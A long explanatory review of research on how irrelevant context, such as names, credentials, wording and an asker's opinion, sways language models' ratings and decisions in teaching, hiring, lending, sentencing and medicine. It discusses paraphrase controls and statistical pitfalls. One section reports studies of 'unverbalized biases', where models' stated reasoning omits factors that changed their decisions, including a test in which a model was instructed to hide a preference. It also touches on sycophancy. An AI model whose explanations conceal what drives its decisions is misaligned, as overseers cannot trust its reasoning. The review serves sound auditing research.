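The groups' average scores will differ if one group has more experienced teachers, because experience added 1.06 points to Gemini's ratings of classroom management. Suppose 80% of one group were experienced and 20% were beginners, while the other group was split evenly. With lessons of equal quality, the first group's average would be 0.3 × 1.06 = 0.32 points higher. A parity audit would detect this gap but couldn't trace it to experience unless the auditor compared teachers with similar experience. The audit couldn't detect the effect of the asker's opinion if the coaches asking for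 ratings were equally generous to both groups.

The study's main tests used a single pair of statements for most contexts, so another wording might give a different shift. Repeating an identical prompt controls for randomness but not for rewording. The negative statements are also extreme, since few teachers have had no training at all. The lessons all come from one subject, and Nam and Demszky report only signed averages, which hide changes in opposite directions.

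The models were also not very good raters. On instructional support, the highest Spearman's rank correlation between any model's ratings and the experts' was 0.30, where 1 means they ranked the lessons in the same order and 0 means their rankings were unrelated. A school would have reason to doubt these ratings even without any context in the prompt.

There is some evidence of similar effects outside schools. *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which GPT-4o mini scored identical manuscripts lower when the prompt attributed them to less prestigious institutions.

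### When the model knows little about the person

The amount of other information in the prompt can change the size of the effect. Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models*, asked six models to act as school counsellors. They wrote 900 short descriptions of students and varied one label in each, such as "low-income" or "Hispanic male". Unlike the teacher study, this one included a neutral control, "a student". The models chose from four options, scored from 1 to 4, and gave 243,000 answers in total.

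The largest effects of social class appeared when the prompt contained little besides the label. In questions about plans after graduation, low-income students scored 0.59 points below the control and affluent students 0.39 above it, a difference of almost one point. Race had mixed effects. African American girls scored 0.37 points above the control in college counselling, while Hispanic boys scored 0.36 below it in advice on extracurricular activities.

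The average absolute shift fell from 0.19 points with vague descriptions to 0.07 when the prompt included grades and attendance. The models seem to use the label to fill in missing information. But DeepSeek Reasoner still rated labelled students 0.29 points above the control on average when the prompt included unremarkable grades and attendance figures.

When a description criticized a student vaguely, calling them "inconsistent and sometimes disengaged" without giving figures, nearly every labelled group scored higher than the unlabelled student. Adamczyk and colleagues suggest that some of their results may come from training that overcorrected for prejudice. The higher ratings for Black teachers in the teacher study might have the same cause, but neither study tested this.

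More information does not fully solve the problem, since the teacher study supplied whole transcripts and still found shifts of more than a point. A transcript may leave more room for interpretation than figures a model can read directly, such as a grade average or an attendance rate, because the model has to judge whether a discussion deepened anyone's understanding.

### Are more capable models harder to sway?

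Nam and Demszky conclude that robustness doesn't improve with capability. The commercial models ranked the lessons more like the experts did, with rank correlations of 0.32 to 0.45 on classroom management, compared with 0.07 to 0.28 for the small open models. But irrelevant context often moved the commercial models' scores more. Nam and Demszky suggest that a model that is better at picking up cues may also pick up irrelevant ones.

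Their own figures only partly support this. Gemini was highly sensitive to the teacher's background, but GPT-5's scores moved about as little as the Llama models' did. GPT-5 was the most sensitive to the asker's rating, so which models are most sensitive depends on the context. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 are also their makers' smaller, cheaper models, so they are poor examples of highly capable models.

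Weak models can also look robust because their scores barely change, whatever the input. Qwen 7B gave every transcript the same score for imprecise language, and its shifts on that dimension were all practically zero.

Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues (2026), in *EduFair-Bench*, found that capability and demographic fairness were largely unrelated in five AI tutors. Each tutor taught mathematics, physics and chemistry problems to a student simulated by another language model. The tutor's prompt gave one fact about the student's gender, immigration background, first language or family income, while the student's prompt stayed the same. A separate model then scored the tutoring on criteria such as whether the tutor recognised mistakes and gave useful next steps.

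To compare two groups, Zhao and colleagues ranked the problems by how much the tutoring differed and calculated

r = (W⁺ − W⁻) / (W⁺ + W⁻)

W⁺ is the sum of the ranks for problems on which the first group scored higher, and W⁻ is the same sum for the second group. An r of 0 means neither group came out ahead overall, and 1 or −1 means every difference favoured the same group. They treated an absolute value of 0.10 or more as meaningful.

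Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest tutor, reached that level in only one of 12 combinations of subject and characteristic, while Qwen2.5 7B exceeded it in seven. The largest gap, 0.28, occurred when a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model taught physics to students with different first languages. But when the prompt suggested gender and ethnicity only through a name, Llama's gap in physics rose to 0.21, larger than any of GPT-5-mini's gaps with names. Llama's apparent fairness therefore depended on how the prompt conveyed the student's characteristics.

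Five tutors are too few to establish that two properties are unrelated. Noise also inflates the gaps, because Zhao and colleagues averaged absolute values. GPT-5-mini taught only 150 physics problems because of cost, while the open models taught up to 500. With no real effect, the absolute value of r would average about 0.08 for 150 problems and 0.04 for 500, so GPT-5-mini looks somewhat less fair than it is. Real students may also respond differently from simulated ones.

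Meaningless context gives a cleaner test because it contains nothing that could help a model answer. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) placed about 10,000 tokens of made-up words before exam questions and measured how much each question's chance of being answered correctly rose or fell, after subtracting noise. For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the average change on graduate-level science questions was 13.6 percentage points. For GPT-5.5, a stronger model, it was at most 4.9 points on each of the four exams. But gpt-oss-120b, which was less accurate than GPT-5.5 on all four exams, had a smaller average change on three of them.

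A model's size does not reliably predict its sensitivity either. In the test by Kapetanovic and colleagues, the random earlier score lowered Llama's ratings by 0.25 points in the 3-billion-parameter version, 0.01 in the 8-billion version and 0.03 in the 70-billion version. *SyPS* (2026), which measures sensitivity to social cues, found the lowest sensitivity in the largest model it tested, but wide differences among models of 7 to 14 billion parameters.

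The type of context may explain some of these contradictions. Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, studied two families of older models with up to 13 billion parameters. The largest models were four times as resistant as the smallest to false claims in the prompt, but twice as prone to copying arbitrary tokens from it.

Developers' own tests of newer models are more encouraging. *Section 4b*, an online summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, describes a test in which models rated a transcript with or without being told that Claude had written it. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave measurably higher scores when told that Claude was the author, whereas scores from the much stronger Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 shifted by less than 0.2 points out of 10. Anthropic also reports that sycophancy is "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6.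 Anthropic may have trained its later models to be more robust, so these results don't show that capability itself helps.

There seems to be no published context-swap test of the strongest late-2026 models on ratings like these. The closest test is *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which includes Gemini 4 and measures whether models solve easy problems consistently. Each problem comes in four slightly different versions. The five best models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right, but on average they solved all four versions four times in a row for only 86% of the problems. Most of the errors were in reading images, so the results are weak evidence about biased judgement, but they show that the best models can still fail easy tasks when problems are slightly changed and repeated.

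Results for one model may not hold for its successor. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) had earlier and later versions of Claude Opus and Gemini review the same research papers. The acceptance rate fell by 52 percentage points between the Opus versions and 53 between the Gemini versions, while repeating the reviews with the same version changed at most five verdicts. This was a change in strictness rather than in sensitivity to context, but a change in strictness would also affect which papers, or teachers, are close enough to a threshold for an irrelevant sentence to change the decision.

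## Is it mostly people's identity that sways models, and do models say so?

In the teacher-rating study, a sentence about a teacher's training moved the scores more than the teacher's race and sex did. Studies of other decisions disagree about whether identity matters less than other irrelevant facts. The answer depends partly on whether a study counts every factor that changes a decision or only those the model's written reasoning leaves out.

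### Names, credentials and wording

Basu and Chakraborty compared three kinds of context swap across ten types of decision, using 100 short cases for each combination, or 3,000 in total. Demographic swaps changed a name or a stated characteristic such as race, authority swaps changed the prestige of a source or credential, and framing swaps reworded a fact without changing its meaning. Eleven models from eight developers each decided a sample of the cases in both versions.

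The average flip rate was 5.8% for authority swaps, 5.0% for framing swaps and 2.2% for demographic swaps. Basu and Chakraborty conclude that researchers focus too narrowly on demographics. The averages conceal large differences between types of decision:

| Decision | Demographic | Authority | Framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 4.7% | 22.6% | 20.4% |
| Hiring | 2.7% | 10.9% | 4.5% |
| Content moderation | 4.7% | 6.5% | 6.6% |
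| Insurance | 4.5% | 5.5% | 5.6% |
| Healthcare | 0.9% | 3.8% | 3.8% |
| Lending | 0.0% | 3.6% | 3.7% |
| Criminal justice | 3.7% | 2.8% | 1.8% |
| Legal | 0.9% | 0.9% | 2.8% |
| Education | 0.0% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Customer service | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.9% |

Finance accounts for much of the gap. Without it, the averages fall to 3.9% for authority, 3.3% for framing and 1.9% for demographics. The authority swaps in finance may also be relevant. In one, a company's "strong buy" rating comes from either the JP Morgan analyst or the blogger, and an investor might reasonably trust the analyst more.

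Noise is a bigger problem. When Basu and Chakraborty changed only punctuation or a single synonym, about 5% of decisions flipped. The averages for authority and framing are barely above 5%, and the demographic average is below it. Changing a name should cause at least as much random variation as changing a comma, yet it flipped fewer decisions, so 5% probably overstates the noise in the main test. Each figure in the table rests on just 110 or so pairs of answers. Only three of the 30 figures have a 95% confidence interval entirely above 5%: authority in finance, framing in finance, and authority in hiring.

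Qwen3-32B changed 7.7% of its decisions overall, while Claude Opus 4.6 changed 1.3%. Basu and Chakraborty write that demographics were never a model's weakest point, but GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, is an exception in their own figures. It changed its decision in 2% of demographic swaps and 1% of each other kind. With about 100 pairs per kind of swap, that is a difference of one case.

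Realistic cases may produce larger effects. Basu and Chakraborty also gave GPT-5.2 300 cases based on real defendants' records from the COMPAS data. It changed 7.5% of its decisions after demographic swaps, 14% after authority swaps and 16% after framing swaps. Demographic swaps again had the smallest effect, but the authority and framing figures are each based on only 50 cases.

### A search for factors nobody listed

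Basu and Chakraborty chose their swaps in advance, whereas Arcuschin and colleagues built an automated procedure that generates its own. They built it to find unverbalized biases, which are factors that shift a model's decisions but rarely appear in its stated reasoning.

The procedure first sorts the applications into ten groups of similar texts and takes three from each. OpenAI's o3 model reads these 30 applications and proposes concepts that might sway a biased judge, such as the applicant's gender or the tone of the writing. It does not see the tested model's decisions, so they can't influence its proposals. For each concept, o3 writes one instruction for strengthening it and another for weakening or reversing it.

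A second model then edits the applications both ways. To test formality, for example, one version of a loan application says "I have been diligently managing my finances" and the other says "I've been pretty good about handling my money". A third model checks a sample of these pairs for other changes that could affect the decision. If fewer than three quarters of the pairs pass, the procedure drops the concept.

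This check removed 42% of the concepts. One of these was school prestige in hiring, because the edits often changed the degree as well, from a bachelor's at Harvard to a two-year qualification at a community college. The search therefore provides little evidence about the kind of credential that mattered most in Basu and Chakraborty's hiring cases.

Next, the tested model decides on both versions of each application and writes out its reasoning. McNemar's test shows whether significantly more decisions flip in one direction than in the other. The procedure starts with about 200 applications and adds more in stages, stopping early if the effect is clear or has almost no chance of becoming significant. To limit false positives, it uses a stricter threshold when it tests more concepts.

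Finally, another model reads the reasoning in the responses where the decision flipped. If more than 30% of those responses cite the concept as a reason, the procedure drops it. An earlier check also drops concepts that the tested model cites in more than 30% of its responses to the unedited applications.

Arcuschin and colleagues tested the procedure by instructing Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, to favour certain loan applicants. In 40 tests they told the model to hide its preference, and the procedure found 34 of these hidden biases and correctly identified the direction of each. In another 40 tests they told the model to state its preference, and the procedure correctly dropped all 40 biases.

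### What the search found

Arcuschin and colleagues ran the search on three tasks: choosing whom to interview for a software job, approving loans, and admitting students to a selective university. They used 1,336 to 2,500 applications per task. The seven models were Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, QwQ-32B, Grok 4.1 Fast and two sizes of Gemma 3 (12B and 27B). Newer models have since overtaken all of them.

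The search found 52 effects, averaging 3.4 percentage points. The table shows how many models favoured each characteristic but usually didn't cite it, and the range of the shifts in points.

| Favoured characteristic | Hiring | Loans | Admissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 5 models, 2.8–5.1 | 5 models, 1.5–2.8 | 3 models, 2.6–6.0 |
| Black or another ethnic minority | 5 models, 2.7–5.1 | 2 models, 2.0–6.0 | 4 models, 2.6–5.8 |
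| Minority religion | – | 1 model, 3.7 | – |
| Fluent Spanish | 1 model, 4.0 | – | – |
| Good English | – | 3 models, 2.1–4.8 | – |
| Formal writing | – | 2 models, 3.3–4.4 | – |

Every gender effect favoured women, and every race effect favoured minorities. Karvonen and Marks had already found both patterns by hand in the same set of résumés.

One of the largest effects was that Claude Sonnet 4 approved loan applicants from ethnic minorities 6.0 points more often. In one application, a janitor reported an annual income of $156,564. The model described the income as possible fraud in its reasoning and rejected him when the text identified him as Caucasian, but described the same income as strong and approved him when the text identified him as African American.

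The effects of Spanish fluency, good English and formal writing on models' decisions were new findings. For example, Gemma 3 27B approved one applicant's holiday loan when the application was formal but rejected it when the same person wrote casually, although the applicant's income, debts and credit score were the same.

Arcuschin and colleagues also asked whether the preference for Spanish speakers was a preference for multilingual people. They added fluency in Spanish, French, German or Mandarin to 200 résumés and tested four models. Spanish raised the interview rate by 3.5 to 5.0 points, while French and German had little effect. Mandarin had a clear effect on only one model. This suggests the models were responding partly to the ethnic background that Spanish implies. However, the sample was small, and none of these effects was significant after correction for the number of tests.

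In the loan task, Claude Sonnet 4 favoured applicants from minority religions by 3.7 percentage points, or about 92 extra approvals in 2,500 applications. The reported p-value of about one in a million implies that roughly 350 decisions changed with the applicant's religion, about 220 in favour of the minority religion and 130 against. The model's reasoning cited religion in 12.4% of the changed decisions, below the 30% threshold, so the effect counts as unverbalized.

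That figure may understate how often the model cited religion when religion changed its decision. The model answered each version once, at a setting that allows random variation, so many of the 350 decisions probably flipped by chance, and there would have been no reason to cite religion in those cases. If religion caused only the surplus of 92 flips, the model could have cited it in nearly half of them, since it cited religion in 43 or so cases.

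### Effects that the models did cite

The strongest effects are missing from the table because the models cited them. Moving a job applicant's address from a distant country to the employer's city raised the interview rate by 20 points. Adding signs of a willingness to learn raised it by 18 points, and adding international experience raised it by 11.5. In a follow-up test on hiring, good English raised the interview rate by 21.5 points. The models rarely cited good English when deciding on loans, but they cited it in their reasoning 79% of the time in the hiring test, so it was not an unverbalized bias there.

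Grok aside, the search covered 1,926 combinations of model, task and concept. These are the outcomes:

| Outcome | Combinations |
|---|---|
| Dropped because the model often cited the concept in its ordinary responses | 875 |
| Dropped because the model often cited it when the decision flipped | 679 |
| No significant effect | 323 |
| Reported as an unverbalized bias | 49 |

The models therefore cited most of the concepts that o3 proposed. It is unclear how many of these concepts changed decisions, because the procedure dropped most of them before fully testing their effect.

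Of the 49 reported biases, 43 concerned gender, race, ethnicity or religion. Identity accounts for most of the effects that a model's reasoning doesn't mention, but not necessarily for most of the effects on its decisions. This distinction helps to reconcile the search with Basu and Chakraborty's results.

Four of the 49 entries are versions of the same bias, Claude Sonnet 4's preference for women in hiring, and differ in how they signal gender. One might change "Neil" to "Neila", while another changes the pronouns after the name. Counting them separately makes gender look more prominent than it would if each model had one entry per characteristic.

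The 30% threshold is arbitrary, but it probably matters little, because only 8% of concepts with flipped decisions had a citation rate near it, between 20% and 40%.

The model that checks the reasoning is a larger source of error. Its judgments matched those of human reviewers on 84 of 100 samples, and when it was wrong, it more often treated a passing mention as a reason. These mistakes can remove real hidden biases from the results.

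When assessing university applicants, Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned race in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6.0% for GPT-4.1. Sometimes it treated minority status as an advantage that "adds diversity value". On loans, it sometimes called demographics "irrelevant to financial underwriting", but that doesn't prove they had no influence. The search found no unverbalized bias in Grok's admissions decisions, but it had dropped 69 of the 79 concepts before testing them, so the result doesn't show that Grok treated applicants equally.

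Training a model to reason at length did not clearly make it more open about its biases. QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct share a base model, but only QwQ was trained to reason this way. Each had three unverbalized biases on the loan task.

### Do models generally favour women and minorities?

In *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, a report from the conservative American think tank the Manhattan Institute, Rozado (2026) had 20 models choose one person from each of a series of pairs. In 12 scenarios the person chosen got something good, such as a promotion or a mortgage, and in another 12 something bad, such as a layoff or an eviction. Each pair appeared twice, with the gender labels swapped the second time, so that neither gender had better documents overall.

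When the outcome was good, the models chose the woman 56.4% of the time. Changing a candidate's label from male to female therefore raised their chance of being chosen by 12.8 points, from 43.6% to 56.4%. When the prompt had gendered names but no explicit gender field, the women's share fell to 54.1%. When the outcome was bad, the models chose the man 51.3% of the time, close to an even split.

These shifts are larger than those Arcuschin and colleagues found, but the tasks are different. When a model has to pick one of two nearly equal candidates, a slight preference may determine its choice. Rozado cites an earlier study in which models favoured women when comparing two résumés but came closer to parity when they assessed each résumé on its own.

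Ethnicity made very little difference. Across all the models, white candidates were slightly less likely to be chosen for good outcomes, and this gap disappeared when Rozado removed the ethnicity field.

The order of the candidates mattered about as much as their gender. For good outcomes, the models chose the first person listed 57.2% of the time. This measurement is less well controlled than the one for gender, because the repeats swapped the labels but apparently left the documents in the same order. The first documents may have been slightly better by chance, although this should largely average out over hundreds of pairs.

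Other research finds a preference for women. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes an earlier study by Rozado in which nearly all of 22 models favoured women across 70 professions. But the paper also cites evidence that ChatGPT reproduced the masculine language of some job advertisements when it screened candidates, so the direction of the bias may depend on how the task is worded.

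The direction of a model's gender bias can also depend on what it is asked. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) created male and female versions of 2,484 résumés and asked five older models to estimate each person's salary. Every model gave the male versions higher estimates, by 1% to 3% on average. Part of the gap came from wording, since the male versions used words like "decisive" and the female versions used words like "empathetic". When both versions used the same descriptions, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimates in some models. A salary estimate is partly a prediction of what employers pay, so a model could estimate higher salaries for men and still prefer to interview women.

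*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (2026) reports that models favoured female and Black candidates but penalised disabled ones. Demographic effects were small in models trained only to predict text, and much larger in models further trained to follow instructions and human preferences. This fits Arcuschin and colleagues' suggestion that training against prejudice may overcorrect, but overcorrection doesn't explain the penalty for disabled candidates.

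The newest evidence suggests these effects may have become very small in some current models. Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, had GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol score 572 CVs from 0 to 100 using a fixed rubric. They added a gender, ethnicity or region of origin, as a label or through a name. No group's average score differed from the reference group's by more than 0.33 points, and none of the differences was significant for either model.

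Random variation was much larger. When Ul Haq and colleagues ran GPT-6 Luna repeatedly on identical CVs, an average of 30% of the usual top five candidates dropped out of the shortlist, compared with 18% for GPT-6.1 Sol. Adding demographic details changed Luna's shortlists about as much as an ordinary rerun did, and changed Sol's less. Ul Haq and colleagues warn that so much noise could hide a small bias. The fixed rubric may also have limited the influence of identity, so the results may not apply to a model that judges candidates without one.

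### Simulated court judgements

*LLMs on Trial* (Hu, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a study of sentencing, reached the opposite conclusion from Basu and Chakraborty about which factors matter most. It took 1,100 Chinese criminal judgements and asked 16 models, mostly small and now old, to act as the judge. It altered 65 case characteristics that should not affect the sentence, which produced 177,100 versions of the facts.

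Some of the characteristics were demographic, such as the sex, wealth or religion of the defendant, the victim, the lawyers or the judge. Others concerned the crime or the procedure, such as the time of day or whether the court broadcast the trial online. Hu and colleagues excluded cases where the law makes a characteristic relevant. For instance, a defendant's occupation can matter in a bribery case.

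In the main test, which covered 15 of the models, changing one characteristic altered the sentence in 7.5% to 59% of cases, depending on the model. Many of these changes had no consistent direction, so Hu and colleagues also tested whether each characteristic lengthened or shortened sentences on average. They made 96 comparisons per model. At their threshold, chance alone would produce about ten significant results, but the models had between 12 and 39. Only the model with 12 was within the range that chance could easily explain.

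Demographic characteristics produced significant shifts more often than other characteristics. The defendant's wealth, for example, affected sentences in 10 of 13 models. When the defendant's sex had an effect, women generally received shorter sentences, and people registered as rural residents tended to receive longer ones. Earlier research found both patterns among human judges, so the models may have learned them from real judgements.

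However, two of the most influential characteristics had nothing to do with anyone's identity: the level of the court and whether the authorities had imposed pretrial measures such as detention. Higher courts usually hear more serious cases, so a model may have learned to associate them with longer sentences. That association should not matter here, because the facts of the crime stayed the same.

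The disagreement may come from what each study measured. Basu and Chakraborty counted decisions that changed in any direction, while Hu and colleagues counted characteristics that consistently affected the length of a criminal sentence. The studies also tested very different characteristics. A prestigious source makes a claim more believable, whereas an online broadcast of a trial gives a model little reason to change the sentence. So there is no general answer to whether identity matters more than other irrelevant facts.

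The models whose prison sentences were closest to the real ones tended to respond to more of the irrelevant characteristics, probably because the real sentences contained some of the same biases. On average, though, the models' sentences differed from the real ones by more than five years.

### What an audit can miss

An audit that covers only sex and race, like the one New York City requires for hiring tools, would not test for the effects of formal writing, the order of candidates or the prestige of a source. The auditor could add these factors but would still miss others. An automated search can add more, but it may also miss some because it depends on one model to propose factors and another to change each one in the text without changing anything else.

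Reading the model's reasoning can reveal factors that nobody thought to list, such as the 20-point advantage for local job applicants. But religion appeared as a reason in only about one in eight of the loan decisions that flipped. Each explanation might also seem sound on its own, and an auditor can see the inconsistency only by comparing the model's reasoning on two versions of the same application.

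## How can the effect of an attribute be told from the effect of rewording?

If a model changes its answer to a medical question when a tester changes "he" to "she", the cause could be the patient's gender, or the model might have changed its answer after any small edit. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) tested both gender swaps and rewordings that kept the gender the same on 919 questions from MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical exam questions. They left out questions where gender is medically relevant. Swapping the patient's gender changed 14.9% of the answers from an 8-billion-parameter model in the DeepSeek-R1 family. Rewording one sentence changed 14.1%, and chance could easily explain the difference.

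In a 70-billion-parameter model, the gender swap changed 7.4% of the answers and the rewording changed 6.0%. This gap of 1.4 percentage points is statistically significant but much smaller than the 7.4% a tester would have reported without the comparison.

### Why an edit never changes only the attribute

A tester can't change a patient's gender in a prompt without changing some words. One tester might write "patient gender: female", while another might change every pronoun. Each version changes different tokens, and the model may react to those tokens for reasons unrelated to gender.

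Epidemiologists call this a compound treatment. If some people in a study of exercise go for walks and others lift weights, "the effect of exercise" has no single value unless both activities have the same effect. Likewise, "the effect of gender" on a model's answer is well defined only if every way of writing the gender has the same effect. A tester can still measure exactly what one edit does, but it is uncertain whether the model responded to the edit's meaning or its wording.

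Yang and colleagues list three remedies from research on causal inference. A tester can specify the edit so narrowly that only one version is possible, try many versions and show that the effect is stable, or estimate an average effect across versions. They use a form of the third, measuring how much harmless rewording changes the answers and then testing whether the edit of interest changes them more.

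### A paraphrase of the same size

The paraphrase used for comparison has to change about as much of the text as the edit that changes the attribute. When Yang and colleagues paraphrased 5% of the tokens in patients' descriptions, Llama 3.1 8B changed 6% of its answers about whether the patient could manage at home. When they paraphrased 60%, it changed 14%. A one-word gender swap would therefore look harmless next to a thorough paraphrase, even if gender affected the model's answers.

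To match the sizes, they calculated the share of tokens each edit changed and had GPT-5.2 write a paraphrase that changed the same share. GPT-5.2 got up to 50 attempts to come within half a percentage point. For example, one patient described a "somewhat intense ache" in the arms after sneezing. The gender swap changed one of the message's 58 tokens, and the matched paraphrase changed "somewhat" to "fairly".

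The main test then compares the two edits on each case. For case i, let

Dᵢ = JSD(original, swapped) − JSD(original, paraphrased)

where JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's answer probabilities for the two prompts. If D̄ is the average of Dᵢ over n cases and s is its standard deviation, the test statistic is

t = D̄ / (s / √n)

A large positive t means that the swap changed the answers more than the paraphrase did. Flip rates give only one number per dataset, so to compare them, Yang and colleagues repeatedly drew random samples of the cases and checked how often the swap's flip rate was no higher than the paraphrase's.

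They also checked that the method could detect a real effect. When the question was "Is this patient male?", the gender swap changed Llama 8B's answer 84 percentage points more often than the paraphrase did. Adding a year to the patient's age, which should make no difference to that question, had no clear effect.

In simulations, the divergence test detected moderate effects that flip rates usually missed. Flip rates are especially weak when a model gives nearly everyone the same answer. But testers need the model's probabilities to calculate the divergence, and many companies don't reveal them.

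### Earlier audits with the control added

Yang and colleagues then applied this control to data from earlier audits. MedPerturb, which Gourabathina and colleagues published in 2025, contains 100 patient descriptions, some written by GPT-4 and others taken from a Reddit forum. Models decide whether each patient should manage at home, visit a clinic, or receive resources such as lab tests. The edits swap or remove the patient's gender, add uncertain language such as "I think", or add colourful language such as exclamations and "really". Gourabathina and colleagues had concluded that changes in gender and style influenced models more than they influenced human experts.

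The re-analysis used 120 tests, one for each combination of two Llama 3.1 models, four edits, three questions and five measures of change. The edit had a significantly larger effect than the matched paraphrase in only five tests, all of which involved colourful language and the smaller model. On the question about managing at home, the share of answers that flipped was 17 percentage points higher with colourful language than with the paraphrase. Neither gender edit had a significant effect on any question.

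Yang and colleagues would have reached a different conclusion if they had relied on the teacher-rating study's control, which repeats identical prompts. They tested the 24 combinations of edit, question and model against this control, and in 14 the edit changed the answers more than repeated sampling did. In 12 of those 14, the edit did not change the answers significantly more than a paraphrase did. Some of this difference may arise because the two tests used different statistics. Still, repeated runs can show only that a model reacted to an edit, and it might have reacted to any other edit too.

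Q-Pain, a 2021 dataset by Logé and colleagues, tests whether models deny pain treatment to some groups more often than others. The original study found significant gaps between racial and gender groups in GPT-2 Large, a very old model, mostly to the disadvantage of Asian men. Yang and colleagues repeated the study and found five significant gaps among 28 pairs of groups. For four of the five, a matched paraphrase also significantly changed the probability of denying treatment. This casts doubt on race as the explanation, but the effects of race and paraphrasing could still differ in size.

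DiscrimEval, which Tamkin and colleagues introduced in 2023, covers yes-or-no decisions about people. The original audit reported discrimination by Claude 2.0, an early Anthropic model. Yang and colleagues used the two Llama models, so their results can't overturn the original finding. They compared a white 60-year-old man with 14 other profiles that differed in age, race or gender, across 70 scenarios.

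Before controlling for rewording, the effects were large and similar to those in Claude 2.0. In the 70-billion-parameter model, describing the person as Black raised the log-odds of a "yes" by 1.00 on average, enough to turn a 50% chance of approval into 73%. Log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "yes" to the probability of "no". But none of the 14 contrasts produced significantly more change than a matched paraphrase in either model.

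### Equal amounts of change can hide a direction

These tests compare how much the answers changed, but not in which direction. In the earlier bank example, the golf and pet swaps each changed 20% of the decisions, but only the golf swap favoured one version. If a paraphrase also changed 20% of the decisions without favouring either version, a test based on flip rates would not distinguish its effect from that of the golf swap.

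The null result on DiscrimEval has this weakness because none of the five measures records the direction of a shift. Discrimination implies a consistent direction, and the uncontrolled effects had one. Paraphrases could have moved the log-odds just as far in individual scenarios, with shifts that averaged out to zero. To rule out a consistent effect of race, a tester would also have to compare the average signed shifts.

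Yang and colleagues do use a test of direction, a regression, where the swaps run both ways. Let dᵢ be +1 if the tester changes a man into a woman in text i and −1 for the reverse. Let Δᵢ be the log-odds for the swapped text minus the log-odds for the paraphrase. The model is

Δᵢ = β dᵢ + εᵢ

where β is the effect of a swap to female and εᵢ is everything else. With equal numbers of swaps each way, the estimate is

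β = ½ (average Δ for swaps to female − average Δ for swaps to male)

Subtracting the paraphrase's log-odds removes any effect that swapping and paraphrasing share, and the formula for β also removes any effect that is the same for swaps in both directions. For example, suppose that swapping gendered words in either direction lowers the log-odds by 0.2 more than paraphrasing does, and that a swap to female lowers them by a further 0.5 while a swap to male raises them by 0.5. The average Δ is then −0.7 for swaps to female and +0.3 for swaps to male, so β is ½(−0.7 − 0.3) = −0.5.

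Yang and colleagues found something close to this with Bias in Bios, a dataset of professional biographies. They asked two Qwen3 models whether the person in each of 4,472 biographies was a professor or a nurse. Changing the person to a woman lowered the log-odds of "professor" by 0.52 in the smaller model and 0.49 in the larger one, and neither effect is plausibly due to chance.

The effect rarely changed an answer, because the log-odds were usually far from zero. They varied between biographies with a standard deviation of about 15 to 20, so a shift of half a point mattered only in very close cases. The share of answers that flipped was less than one percentage point higher for the gender swap than for the paraphrase. The same shift would matter much more in borderline cases, where it would lower a 50% chance of "professor" to 38%.

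Many of the results in earlier sections measure the direction of a change, which partly protects them from this problem. Arcuschin and colleagues used McNemar's test, so flips in random directions could not produce their effects. The teacher-rating study found that formal education raised every model's ratings of instructional support, which random sensitivity to wording would be unlikely to do. Raw flip rates, such as those in Basu and Chakraborty's comparison of names, credentials and framing, are more vulnerable.

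However, a name could lower scores consistently just by being rare, so the direction of the effect alone doesn't show that the attribute caused it. Testing several names for the same group would help to rule this out.

### What a null result leaves open

The paraphrase control assumes that a paraphrase keeps the meaning, which is hard to guarantee in medicine. Even "fairly intense" may suggest slightly more pain than "somewhat intense". Larger rewrites can change the meaning more. For the patient whose arms hurt after sneezing, GPT-5.2 had to expand the message to approach the length of the colourful edit, and it added that the pain is "more of an ache than a sharp stab", which the patient never said.

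If a paraphrase changes the medical facts, the model should sometimes change its answer. The paraphrase control then overstates how sensitive the model is to wording alone, and a real effect of gender has to be larger to be detected. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their null results as a failure to distinguish an effect from rewording, which is a weaker claim than that no effect exists.

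This problem is probably small for the gender edits. Nearly all the matched paraphrases changed as few tokens as the gender edits did, and gender also had no significant effect compared with a simpler control that added the sentence "A family member came with me to the appointment."

Small samples are a bigger concern. MedPerturb has 100 cases, so with flip rates near 8%, the difference between two edits has a margin of error of roughly 7 percentage points. Even on the 919 MedQA questions, the reported p-value implies a margin of about 2.6 points for the smaller model. The flip rate from changing gender could therefore have been up to 3 points higher than the rate from paraphrasing without the test detecting it.

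### Discrimination or general instability?

If a model changes about 15% of its answers when the prompt changes the patient's gender, and about 15% when the prompt is only reworded, it has a serious problem, but the evidence that it discriminates by gender is weak. If the changes have no consistent direction, men and women with the same symptoms will get the same advice on average. The model may then have intervention invariance with respect to gender, and the gender label won't create a parity gap.

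The model still lacks counterfactual invariance because many of its answers depend on something irrelevant. A strict version of counterfactual fairness would count every answer that changes with gender as a violation, whether or not a paraphrase also changes it. A loan applicant refused after a gender swap would have the same complaint even if swapping in a synonym could also have led to a refusal.

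The paraphrase result makes the robustness problem more serious. A flaw that appeared only when gender changed might affect a minority of cases, but sensitivity to wording makes every patient's answer depend partly on how the question happens to be phrased.

### Consistent and erratic models

In their call-centre study, Mayilvaghanan and colleagues repeated identical prompts to distinguish skew from instability. They describe Claude 3.5 Haiku as predictable but skewed, and DeepSeek-R1 as unstable.

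"Skewed" may be too strong, because Haiku might react to any rewording, and a flip rate has no direction. The study happens to include a rough check, because some of its swaps changed only the agent's style of speech. These are the average flip rates across the 18 models:

| What changed | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing (same prompt again) | 3.8% |
| Agent's ethnicity, by name only | 6.0% |
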